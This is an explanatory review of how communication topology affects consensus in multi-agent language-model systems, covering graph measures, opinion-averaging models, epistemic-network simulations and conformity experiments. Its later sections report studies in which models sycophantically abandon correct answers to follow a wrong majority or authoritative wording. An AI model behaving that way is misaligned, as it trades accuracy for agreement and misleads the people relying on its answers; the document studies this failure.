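# Communication Topology and Premature Consensus in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems

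## Agents, connections and premature consensus

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of language models (programs that produce text in reply to text) that exchange messages while working on one task. Each agent is one instance of a model with its own prompt and its own context, which is all the text the instance receives as input. Several agents can run on the same model.

The builder of a multi-agent system has to decide which agents read which others' output, and when. This pattern of who reads whom is the system's communication topology. It affects how much the exchange costs, since providers charge by the amount of text a model processes. It also affects how soon the agents agree, whether they agree on the right answer, and how far one agent with unusual priorities can move the rest. Fast agreement costs less, but a group can settle on an answer before its members have used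 what they collectively know. Much of the research on topology is about whether a different arrangement would have prevented this.

### Six agents and one mathematics problem

Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, gave mathematics problems to groups of six agents, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to work on through multi-agent debate. Du, Li and colleagues had introduced this procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). In one debate from that paper, two agents solved a problem about a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. They had to find the total number of gems. There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the answer is 595.

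The agents first answer alone. Copies of one model can give different answers because the program picks each next word partly at random. In the chest problem, one agent set up its equation wrongly, tried some values and got 225, while the other calculated 595.

In each revision round, the program copies the other agents' answers from the previous round into each agent's context and asks for an updated answer. All agents revise at the same time. After reading the other agents' answers, the agent that had answered 225 found the right number of rubies, but it subtracted 35 a second time when it counted the emeralds and got 560. One round later, it wrote that it agreed with 595. That message contains no calculation, so a reader of the transcript cannot tell whether the agent had checked the answer or merely adopted it.

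If the agents still differ after the last round, a vote decides, and the most common answer becomes the group's answer. Without the rounds in the middle, the procedure reduces to self-consistency, a standard baseline that samples several independent answers from one model and takes the most common. Whatever debate adds beyond self-consistency has to come from the reading. (Papers number the rounds differently. Li and colleagues count the independent answers as round 1; in what follows a round is one cycle of reading and answering again, so the independent answers come before the first round.)

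### Drawing who reads whom

In a system of six agents, each agent might read the responses of all five others or of only two. Researchers draw these arrangements as graphs, in which each agent is a node and a line, called an edge, connects two nodes when one agent can read the other. In the debates of Li and colleagues, edges work both ways, so if agent 1 reads agent 2, agent 2 also reads agent 1. Other systems need edges with a direction. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) draws an arrow from the agent that writes a response to the agent whose context it enters.

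The density of a graph is the number of edges divided by the largest number possible. For N agents and E two-way edges,

D = 2E / (N(N − 1))

Six agents can have up to 15 two-way edges. The density is 1 with all 15 edges and 2/5 with 6, which is enough to join the agents in a ring. Li and colleagues also tested 12 edges (4/5) and 9 edges (3/5). If edges run one way only, twice as many are possible, so the density formula has no factor of 2.

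An agent's degree is the number of agents it has an edge to, and a hub is an agent with a much higher degree than most others. Path length is the number of steps a message needs to get from one agent to another. On a ring of six agents, those on opposite sides are three steps apart. Since a message moves one step per round, what an agent wrote alone at the start cannot reach the opposite agent before the third round, and it arrives only in the form the agents in between gave it.

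Six layouts recur in the literature:

- In a complete graph every agent reads every other, which is the standard arrangement for multi-agent debate.
- In a ring each agent reads only the two beside it.
- In a star one central agent, the hub, exchanges messages with all the others, and these do not read one another.
- In a chain each agent receives the output of the agent before it and passes its own output to the next.
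- In a tree a root agent directs several agents, each of which may direct further agents below it.
- In a layered graph the agents stand in rows, and each agent reads the agents in the row before its own.

*G-Designer* (2024) classifies the software-writing systems ChatDev and MetaGPT as chains, and AutoGen, a framework for building agent systems, as a star. *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) classifies AutoGen as a tree instead, so these labels are loose. The 2025 paper associates chains with step-by-step refinement, trees with hierarchical planning, stars with central control, and complete graphs with the widest sharing of information.

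Networks with the same density can have different layouts. A chain of six agents and a star of six agents both have five edges and, if messages run both ways, a density of 1/3. A message from one end of the chain to the other takes five steps, while no message in the star needs more than two. A designer therefore has to choose where the connections go as well as how many to include.

*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) uses only directed graphs without loops, so that information cannot flow back to an agent that has already done its part. Rings and complete graphs contain loops, so debates on them run in rounds. Liu and colleagues represent both kinds the same way, by drawing a new node for each agent every time it answers. This turns a debate on a complete graph into a layered graph. Six agents that answer once alone and then revise twice, for example, become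 18 nodes in three rows.

### Agreement, correct agreement and premature consensus

Agreement means only that the agents give the same answer. Convergence time is the number of rounds they take to reach agreement. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts the rounds until all agents hold the same judgment. Other work uses a looser threshold, so convergence times from different papers are not always comparable.

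Correct agreement should be measured separately from agreement itself. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports two figures for debates among three agents. The consensus rate is the share of initially disputed questions that end in unanimity, and the second figure is the share of those unanimous answers that are correct. Excluding questions on which all the agents agreed from the start makes sense because they had no disagreement to resolve. A high consensus rate can include many wrong answers. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three different models debate multiple-choice exam questions, and 23.9% of the questions on which the models initially disagreed ended with all three agreeing on a wrong answer.

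Premature consensus is agreement that agents reach before they have used the information and alternatives available to them, so that further rounds no longer correct errors. It is defined by how the group reached its answer, not by whether the answer is wrong. Suppose six agents work on the chest problem, and four answer 560 while two give the correct answer, 595. If all six answer 560 a round later, the consensus is both wrong and premature, because the group dropped a correct calculation that its members could have read. If all six had independently answered 560, the group would be just as wrong, but it would have had no alternative to neglect, and changing which agents read each other's answers would not have supplied one. If the four had switched to 595 merely because the other two sounded confident, the consensus would be correct by luck but still premature.

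In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared 500 successful debates with failed ones, using labels that a language model assigned from the transcripts. Premature consensus appeared in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones, so a group can agree too early and still get the right answer. The comparison does not establish that early agreement caused the failures, because hard questions could produce both.

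Agreement is also weaker evidence when agents have read one another's answers than when they have answered separately. If six agents answer separately and agree, each answer lends some support to the others, though less if the agents are copies of one model and share its blind spots. Once they have read one another's answers, five of the six may simply have copied the sixth. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a control in which the same three agents reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds but saw only their own answers. Across three models, debate produced unanimous wrong answers more often than the control did, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. Since both groups had the same number of rounds, extra thinking cannot explain the gap.

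Some disagreements have no correct answer to check the outcome against. A value deviation is a difference between one agent's expressed priorities or norms and those of the other agents or the designer. Suppose six agents are advising a company on whether to announce a fault in a product. Five put the customers' safety first, while the sixth keeps returning to the company's reputation. To measure such differences, Liu and colleagues take 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, a psychological questionnaire, and ask each agent ten yes-or-no questions about each value. A separate language model scores every response from 0 to 10, and the average is the agent's score for that value. If five agents score 3 on "preserving public image", one of the survey's values, and the sixth scores 9, the deviation is 6 points. One can then observe whether the five move towards the sixth over successive rounds.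 Here too, unanimity doesn't show that the outcome is good, since the group may have adopted the deviant's priorities.

### Repeated averaging

The simplest model of how connected agents influence one another comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who proposed it in 1974 for groups of people. Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, gives a compact account. Each agent's opinion is a number between 0 and 1, for instance the probability it assigns to 595 being the right answer. In every round each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it reads and its own:

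x_i(t + 1) = Σ_j a_ij · x_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is the opinion of agent i after t rounds, and a_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. No weight is negative, each agent's weights sum to 1, and a_ij is zero when i does not read j. The weights do not change between rounds.

Under this rule, the agents always reach consensus if a path leads from every agent to every other and the network does not allow opinions to cycle forever. In Wolitzky's three-agent example of such a cycle, one agent averages the opinions of the other two and ignores its own, while the other two copy the first. Starting from 1, 0, 0, the opinions become 0, 1, 1, then return to 1, 0, 0, and keep alternating. In a connected group, this cannot happen if at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion.

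Suppose six agents each give equal weight to themselves and to every neighbour. On the complete graph, each weight is 1/6, so all six agents calculate the same average and agree completely after one round.

On the ring each agent has two neighbours, so it gives a weight of 1/3 to each neighbour's opinion and to its own. Let the opinions around the ring be 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, with an average of 0.5. After one round the agent at 0.9 moves to (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3, about 0.77, and the agent opposite it moves from 0.1 to about 0.23. The gap between them shrinks to two thirds of its previous size in every round, from 0.8 to 0.53, then 0.36, 0.24, 0.16, 0.11 and 0.07. It takes six rounds to fall below a tenth of its original size.

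This starting pattern is the slowest to fade on a ring of six, because neighbours hold similar opinions and the main disagreement is between opposite sides, which no edge connects directly. If high and low opinions alternated around the ring, each agent would read two opponents, and the differences would shrink to a third of their size in one round. An eigenvalue of the table of weights is a factor by which the table rescales some pattern of opinions without changing its shape. The factor for the slowest pattern is the second-largest eigenvalue by absolute size. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) explain in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* that this number governs the speed of convergence in the averaging model generally, and that it is 0 on a complete graph with equal weights.

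The same calculation for all four densities that Li and colleagues used gives the following.

| Density | Agents each agent reads | Peer answers read per round, whole group | Slowest disagreement shrinks per round to | Rounds until below a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (complete graph) | 5 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| 4/5 | 4 | 24 | 1/5 | 2 |
| 3/5 | 3 | 18 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 2/5 (ring) | 2 | 12 | 2/3 | 6 |

The ring requires the fewest readings per round, but its six rounds take 72 readings, against 30 for the single round on the complete graph. A designer who insists on near-agreement therefore saves no readings by removing edges, at least if agents behave as the model assumes. Removing edges does save readings when the designer fixes the number of rounds in advance and lets a vote settle any remaining disagreement. The gap in rounds widens with more agents. On a ring of 12, the slowest disagreement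 takes 25 rounds to fall below a tenth of its initial size, while a complete graph of any size needs one round.

In this model, the ring and the complete graph reach consensus at different speeds, but both converge to the plain average of the opening opinions, which is 0.5 in the example. Wolitzky states that all agents have equal influence on the final consensus exactly when the weights each agent receives sum to 1, as the weights it gives do. Equal weighting meets this condition whenever all agents have the same degree. In a star it does not, and the hub's opinion counts for more. Delay by itself doesn't improve the answer, so if slower agreement ever does, the agents must be doing something besides averaging in the extra rounds.

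Language models may well reach answers that averaging their opinions could not produce, since they exchange arguments as well as numbers. Du and colleagues describe debates in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still ended on the right one. If six agents all give the right answer a low probability, averaging cannot produce a high one. Other measurements also fit the averaging model imperfectly. Yazici and colleagues found that networks of language-model agents converged at about the predicted speed but to a different final opinion. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, recorded agents moving outside the range of the opinions available to them, which no weighted average can do.

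## Deciding whether the task rewards slower agreement

Slower agreement can help if the agents use the extra rounds to find out something new, instead of only averaging the opinions they began with. The best-known argument for sparse connections, from the philosophy of science, is that researchers mostly collect evidence on ideas they already favour, so a community that agrees early may stop collecting the evidence that would have corrected it.

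### How a group can lose the better option for good

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) begins with four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one. They understand the old treatment well, and working on it would teach them nothing about the new one. Researchers A, B, C and D put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better, so only C and D test the new one.

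Suppose the new treatment is better, but both trials come out slightly against it. In Zollman's example, each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each bad result therefore multiplies a researcher's odds on the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. D started with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, about 1.94. After she reads both results, her odds fall to 0.86, a probability of 0.46. The other three researchers' probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30 and 0.32.

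All four agents' credences are now below one half, so they all work on the old treatment. Nobody will test the new treatment again, and trials of the old one cannot change these credences, so the group has permanently lost the better treatment. The probability that this happens in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

If D had not read C's result, she would have been at 0.56 and run another trial. This would happen if the four were on a ring in the order A, C, B, D, where C and D do not read each other. After the same two bad results, C drops to 0.41 and gives up, but D continues alone. Three good results in a row from D would lift B, who reads D, from 0.30 to 0.59. B would then start testing the new treatment too, and C, who reads B, would see the results. The ring gives the group a chance to recover but does not guarantee it, since one more bad result would push D below one half as well.

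This depends on two assumptions. First, the researchers choose what to test, so their beliefs determine what evidence they get. Second, testing the option they fall back on gives them no information about the one they dropped. If either assumption fails, evidence on the new treatment can keep coming in after everyone has abandoned it.

Zollman simulated larger groups with a model published in 1998 by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. The agents started with random beliefs, and each run continued until everyone had dropped the better option or everyone was more than 99.99% sure of it. Over 10,000 runs per setting, rings settled on the better option more often than complete graphs, but complete graphs were faster in the runs where they succeeded. Zollman then tried every possible network of three to six agents. Among the six-agent networks, density predicted success better than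 any other common graph measure. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few edges that removing any one would have split the group in two.

The complete graph of six agents was less reliable than the most reliable network of six because its agents more often stopped trying the better option. When only one agent was still trying it, the complete graph was almost three times as likely to have nobody trying it a round later. If the old option is better, the agents in every network end up choosing it, and the connections affect only how long that takes.

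### How narrow the benefit is

In these simulations, the better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran them with other success rates and found that the ring's advantage quickly disappeared as the gap between the options widened. With ten agents, that advantage was under 2 percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and zero from 52.5% upwards.

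Sampling noise explains why. Each agent tries its preferred option 1,000 times per round. In Zollman's setting, it has to distinguish a success rate of 50.1% from one of 49.9%. The expected counts are 501 and 499 successes, but chance typically moves the count by about 16, so misleading rounds are common. If the rates are instead 52.5% and 47.5%, the expected counts are 525 and 475, and a whole group will rarely confuse them, however its members are connected.

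Larger groups need less protection from premature consensus because they collect more data. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, the complete graph found the better option in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete graph. Few designers would accept nearly a hundred times as many rounds to gain 0.88 percentage points.

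Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse connections help only when the options are nearly equal, the group is small, and each round brings little data. In their model, sparse connections slowed agreement but never made it less accurate. Many groups of language-model agents are small, with three to six members, and arguably get little data each round, since one answer from each agent is not much evidence. Whether the options are nearly equal depends on the question, and they are not if an agent working alone usually gets it right.

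Rosenstock and colleagues point out that, even where the advice holds, it is odd for a group to share less just when good information is hardest to get. They prefer other remedies, such as demanding more evidence before anyone drops an option, or having some members keep investigating the option that looks worse. Simulations that Kummerfeld and Zollman published in 2016 support the second remedy. In groups of eight, the ring did better than the complete graph when agents tried the option that looked worse 5% of the time, but the complete graph did better when they tried it 35% of the time. Agents that explore enough on their own do not need limits on seeing one another's results. In a language-model system, a designer could try for the same effect without changing the graph by instructing one agent to keep working on the minority answer.

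### Searching among many solutions

Choosing between two treatments is an unusually simple task. A group writing a program or designing a part has thousands of possible solutions, and its members can improve on what others have found. Researchers picture such a task as a landscape in which each point is a solution and its height is the payoff. A smooth landscape has one peak, which anyone can reach by always moving uphill. A rugged landscape has many peaks, so a searcher who accepts only improvements gets stuck on the nearest one.

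David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups on rugged landscapes in 2007, and their results agreed with Zollman's. Their agents copied the best solution they could see or tried to improve their own. In a complete graph, the whole group soon adopted the best early solution and stopped looking for others. Agents that could see only their near neighbours' solutions improved more slowly but eventually reached better ones.

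Five years later an experiment with people gave the opposite result. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, report 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16. Each player picked points on a hidden two-dimensional landscape for 15 rounds and saw the choices and payoffs of three others. Mason and Watts used eight networks, all with the same number of connections. What varied was the average path length. Groups with shorter paths earned more, even on complex landscapes. (An overview of the field from 2025, Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks*, lists this experiment among those in which limiting information helped. That is the reverse of what Mason and Watts concluded.)

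In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) produced both results with one simulation by changing how the agents copied. They put 100 agents on ten networks, including the eight from Mason and Watts, and ran each combination 1,000 times for 200 steps. A solution was a string of 15 digits. At each step, an agent looked at three of its contacts and considered either their highest-payoff solution or their most common one, depending on the copying rule. It adopted that solution only if it had a higher payoff than its own. Otherwise, it changed one digit of its own solution and kept the change if the payoff rose.

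Networks that spread information slowly did better on rugged landscapes when agents considered the best solution, as Lazer and Friedman had found, but faster networks did better when agents considered the most common solution, as Mason and Watts had found. This is probably because a common solution is often no improvement on what an agent already has, so the agent goes back to searching on its own. Agents following this rule keep exploring even when well connected, and a fast network helps spread what they find. Agents that follow the best solution already converge quickly, and a fast network makes this worse. Considering the most common solution gave the higher payoff in every network.

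This explanation is less certain for the people in the 2012 experiment, because Barkoczi and Galesic did not know what rule the players used. They inferred it from the published data, in which players were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts had chosen. Another experiment also fits their account. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, had groups of people compete to build better statistical models. Their interface encouraged players to accept only improvements and displayed other players' scores on a leader board, which pushes people towards copying the best. In every trial, the group with the slower network did better on both its average solution and its best one.

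Following the crowd worked well in the 2016 simulation because agents compared payoffs first and never adopted a worse solution. A language-model agent in a debate usually has no payoff to consult, only the other agents' answers and arguments. If it adopts the most common answer without checking, Barkoczi and Galesic's result in favour of fast networks does not carry over, because they did not simulate that behaviour.

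Agents can also use their connections to collaborate. In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) gave each of 16 simulated agents one of 100 skills, which let it see certain improvements that agents without that skill could not. An agent could copy its best neighbour, or it could collaborate by staying where it was and learning what improvements its neighbours could see from there. A chain did better than a complete graph when agents only copied, but the complete graph did better when they only collaborated.

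On rugged landscapes, when fully connected agents only copied each other, their best solution was worse than the best one the same agents found working alone. Copying still raised the average payoff because it brought the weaker agents up to the level of the best. Akçakır and colleagues got the benefits of both collaboration and copying by having well-connected agents collaborate first and copy later.

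Multi-agent debate seems to lie somewhere between these two activities. Agents that read only each other's final answers can do little but copy them, while agents that read each other's reasoning might find an error in their own, as the agent in the chest problem partly did when it corrected the number of rubies. But the simulated agents had different skills to share. Six copies of one model with the same prompt have less to share, so exchanging full explanations doesn't guarantee the gains from collaboration.

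### Sixteen language-model agents on the same eight networks

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeated the Mason–Watts experiment with language models. Sixteen instances of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, searched a grid of 101 by 101 cells for 15 rounds. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 100, and exactly one cell had the maximum. In each round, each agent received its own past choices and payoffs and those of its three neighbours, then picked a cell. Each agent was instructed to maximize its own total payoff.

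The researchers used the original eight graphs, whose average path lengths range from 2.20 to 3.87 steps. They made 60 landscapes at three levels of difficulty, with zero, three or eight secondary peaks in addition to the main one. Each type of agent played 480 games, one for every combination of landscape and graph. All eight graphs have 24 edges, a density of 0.2, so the experiment compares only layouts and cannot show whether a complete graph would have done better or worse.

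With the default prompt, 7,677 of the agents' 7,680 first choices were the cell at the centre of the grid, so after one round an agent and its three neighbours knew the payoff of one cell instead of a possible four. In a second version, the researchers added a sentence telling the agents to pick their first cell at random. They also tested two conventional search programs, which fit a surface to the payoffs seen so far and choose the next cell by a fixed formula. Finally, they reanalysed 232 of the games that people had played for Mason and Watts.

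| | Default prompt | Random first choice | Search programs | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average payoff per extra step of average path length | −0.41 | −1.37 | −0.99 and −1.26 | −4.65 |
| p-value of that change | 0.62 | 0.003 | 0.026 and 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Average payoff in the last round | 84–91 | 93–97 | 97–100 | not comparable |
| Games in which some agent found a payoff of 99 or more | 25–54% | 62–76% | 91–99% | not comparable |
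| Choices within 3 cells of a neighbour's previous choice | 77% | 86% | 74–75% | 54% |
| Correlation between such copying and payoff | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.69 |

(The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this steep if path length made no difference. Ranges cover the three levels of difficulty or the two search programs. The people played on different landscapes, so the size of their slope is not comparable either, only its direction.)

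Longer paths lowered the payoff of the agents with random first choices, which agrees with Mason and Watts. For the default agents, the slope has the same sign but could easily be chance. This does not prove that the network had no effect on them. The two slopes differ by 0.96, which is less than twice the standard error of the difference if the two sets of games are independent. The extra sentence may have made the network matter more, but the experiment does not establish this.

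The extra sentence had a much clearer direct effect, raising the average payoff by 9.44 points. Moving from the longest paths to the shortest raised the same agents' payoff by about 2.3 points, and that of any of the simulated agents by less than 3. A designer of this system who chose carefully among the eight graphs but ignored the agents' first moves would have missed most of the available improvement.

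By the last round, the network no longer had a detectable effect on the payoff of any of the simulated agents. Every slope was smaller than 0.3 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. With short paths, the agents reached a good area sooner and collected higher payoffs on the way, but with long paths they did not find a better area in the end. This counts against the idea that slower spread protects exploration, at least over 15 rounds.

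The agents needed some protection from premature consensus. In the random version, they began 42 to 54 cells apart on average and ended 2 or 3 cells apart, while the people ended 10 cells apart. Yet in 24% to 38% of those games, no agent had found a payoff of 99 or more. With the default prompt, the figure was 46% to 75%. These groups had gathered in one place without finding the highest payoffs, and the longer communication paths did not prevent it. He et al. suggest that the agents converged within a few rounds on every graph, after which their neighbours had little new to report.

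The advantage of short paths did not depend on difficulty. In *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, a review of research on human and language-model groups, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) say that dense groups do best on smooth landscapes and slower networks do better as landscapes become more rugged. If that held here, the advantage should have shrunk or reversed on the landscapes with eight secondary peaks. He and colleagues tested for such an interaction and found none for any of the four types of simulated agent.

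They also conclude that the language-model agents copied positions without much regard to payoff, because copying and payoff were only weakly correlated. That may be right, but the measure of copying is crude because it counts an agent as copying whenever it picks a cell near a neighbour's last choice, even if the agent was already there. A group that has found the peak and stays on it therefore scores high on both copying and payoff. The search programs found the peak far more often than the language-model agents did, which could explain some of the gap in correlations.

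These results all come from one model, one prompt template and one kind of task, and the habit of starting at the centre may be specific to that setup. Still, this is the closest test of the old disagreement so far using language-model agents, and it does not support slowing agents down by lengthening the paths between them.

### Questions to ask about a task

A designer can start by asking whether the group could wrongly abandon an option for good. In the chest problem it probably could not, because the problem statement stays in every agent's context. Any agent can redo the calculation and bring back a discarded 595, though nothing forces it to. The risk is greater when, for example, six agents are looking for the cause of a software fault and have two possible explanations and slow, expensive tests. If each agent tests only the explanation it favours, early agreement means that the group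 stops gathering evidence on the other one, as with Zollman's researchers. Sparse connections might help. A rule that someone keeps testing the less popular explanation until the evidence against it reaches a stated level might also help, and it takes less time.

It also matters whether the group lacks facts or ideas. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment with networks of 16 people. Dense clusters, in which a person's contacts are also in contact with each other, led people to gather more varied information but propose less varied theories. For the software fault, this suggests letting the agents share log files and test results freely while they form their explanations separately. The designer would then need one pattern of connections for evidence and another for conclusions.

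The second question is whether the agents can check an answer. If a test suite or proof checker can recognise a correct solution, only one agent needs to find it, and the others can then safely adopt it. The group needs to try varied approaches until one agent succeeds, then share the solution quickly. If a check can only rank solutions, as when comparing programs by running speed, agents can tell which of two is better but not whether a much better one exists. They may then all settle on the best early solution, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation.

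In many tasks, such as the six agents advising a company on a product fault, agents have no payoff to show them how good a solution is. We can infer little about such tasks from the landscape studies, because every simulated agent and every player in those studies could see how well a solution had done. Without that information, slower agreement gives a correct minority more time to be heard, but it also gives a mistaken majority more time to persuade the rest. The designer has to find out by experiment which happens more often.

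Finally, the designer should work out what is lost by taking longer to agree. In the grid game, agents earned points every round, so those on slow networks lost points while they waited for news. In a debate, only the final answer counts, but the reading costs money. As in the averaging model, using fewer edges does not always reduce that cost. In the simulation with 100 agents, a ring has 200 readings per round and a complete graph has 9,900. But the ring takes 1,977 rounds, or about 395,000 readings in total, while the complete graph takes 20 rounds, or 198,000 readings.

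The benefit also takes enough rounds to appear. Zollman's groups continued until every member had settled, often for hundreds of rounds, and the ring did better because some agents kept testing when others had given up. A debate that ends in a vote after two or three rounds leaves little time for such testing. If sparse connections improve such a debate, as some experiments suggest, this is more likely because fewer agents have copied one another by the time they vote.

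## How premature consensus arises and how to detect it

Voting helps a group because separate mistakes can cancel out, but it doesn't correct mistakes the agents share. Agents may share a mistake from the start or pick it up by reading one another. The communication topology can change only the mistakes that spread between agents, so a designer needs to know how many of the group's errors spread that way.

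### What a vote is worth when agents share errors

Suppose five agents answer a question with two options, each is right 60% of the time, and one agent's success has no bearing on another's. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

Voting among the five agents raises accuracy from 60% to 68%, but accuracy stays at 60% if they always give the same answer.

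Real groups lie somewhere in between. Let r be the average correlation between two agents' being right: 0 if they succeed independently, 1 if they are always right or wrong together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of n agents that are right, when each is right with probability p, as p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r). Independent agents would produce the same variance if their number were

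n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Six answers at r = 0.5 are therefore worth 6/3.5, or about 1.7 independent ones. Adding agents helps little, because the value can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 at r = 0.5.

Measured values are often this low, even for models from different companies that have not read one another's answers. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models had a correlation of about 0.52 and were equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models grading other models' output were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for three models making predictions about shares. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, while a majority of independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.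 The formula is only a rough guide to such losses, since the accuracy of a three-way vote also depends on how often all three models are right together, which pairwise correlations do not determine.

Using better models does not prevent agreement on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree with each other more when they are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

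The right answer is often present in the group but hard to recognise. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of different models look for errors in other models' answers. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have made 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than the better model alone. When one model was clearly stronger, debates that aimed at agreement missed most of this gain. The pair scored close to the average of its members because the stronger model gave up correct judgements.

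Copies of one model start with even less variety. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions to five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o. All five gave the same first answer on 3,852 questions, and the accuracy figures imply that roughly one in seven of these unanimous answers was wrong. These errors arose before the copies communicated, so they are not premature consensus and no choice of edges would have prevented them.

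A unanimous answer is also unlikely to be reviewed. Hao and colleagues ran a second round only on disputed questions, which sensibly saves computation, but an agent that did reconsider a unanimous answer would have seen only agreement. In a separate test, they showed GPT-4o four peer answers that they had constructed. It was right 5.6% of the time when none of the four was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were.

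### Why agents give up right answers

Most experiments on conformity between agents borrow a design from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s had actors give an obviously wrong answer before the real participant spoke. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) uses this design in a benchmark called BenchForm. It tested 11 models on 3,299 reasoning questions, first alone and then after six scripted agents had all given the same wrong answer. The largest model in each of five series lost an average of 23.5% of its right answers. Losses among these five ranged from 10.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 39.7% for Gemma 2 27B, while the small Qwen2-7B lost 95.3%.

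The peers' record mattered too. When they had been right in earlier rounds and then gave a wrong answer, the average loss rose to 31.3%. When they had been wrong earlier and then gave the right answer, the models lost 47.2% of the answers they had got right alone, apparently because they distrusted a correct majority.

These figures do not show how much of the effect comes from the peers. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, supplied a control that earlier studies lacked. They asked six small open-weight models a question, inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked again. The asserted answer was always the wrong option that the model had ranked highest.

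| Inserted text | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check, with no answer asserted | 10.3% |
| "The answer is X", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same line from numbered persons | 57.4% |
| Named peers who are "fairly sure" | 66.8% |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect occurs even when the statement isn't attributed to a speaker. Authoritative wording adds 13 percentage points, and naming an ordinary person adds nothing. Hu and Qu also found that repeating one line could persuade a model more than adding further speakers who agreed. This matters for topology because an agent may receive the same answer from four neighbours, three of which copied it from the fourth, and read it four times much as if four agents had worked it out independently. The same tendency to follow can also help. When the repeated line was correct and had no speaker,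 63.1% of wrong answers became right.

Other set-ups give far lower rates. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models against seven peers that all gave the same wrong answer, and the models adopted that answer in 13.3% of trials. Reasoning step by step before answering halved the rate to 6.7%. Meaningless group labels also changed the rate. Models that answered directly followed a wrong majority 16.4% of the time when the prompt assigned both the model and the majority to "Group Blue", and 4.2% when the majority belonged to "Group Green". These rates depend so much on the model, the question and the prompt that a designer cannot apply a figure from one of these papers to another system.

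A common explanation for premature consensus is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with others at the expense of accuracy, which many researchers attribute to training on human ratings. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested that attribution in *Not Just RLHF* by comparing tuned models from four families with the same models before tuning. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the untuned model gave up right answers at least as often, so the tendency probably comes from the original training on text. In one tuned model, three anonymous arguments for a wrong answer overturned 36% of right answers. Adding a closing sentence saying that all three perspectives agreed raised this to 81%. A program that collects answers for the agents should therefore avoid announcing a consensus.

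The evidence is mixed on how much one dissenter helps. In Asch's experiments, a single ally cut people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Kumarappan and Mujoo also found a large drop, of 54 to 73 percentage points, when one agent argued for the right answer. But Soffer and colleagues found that a correct ally from the majority's own group made no difference, and one from the opposing group could strengthen a wrong majority's influence. The results may differ because Kumarappan and Mujoo's dissenter gave an argument, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

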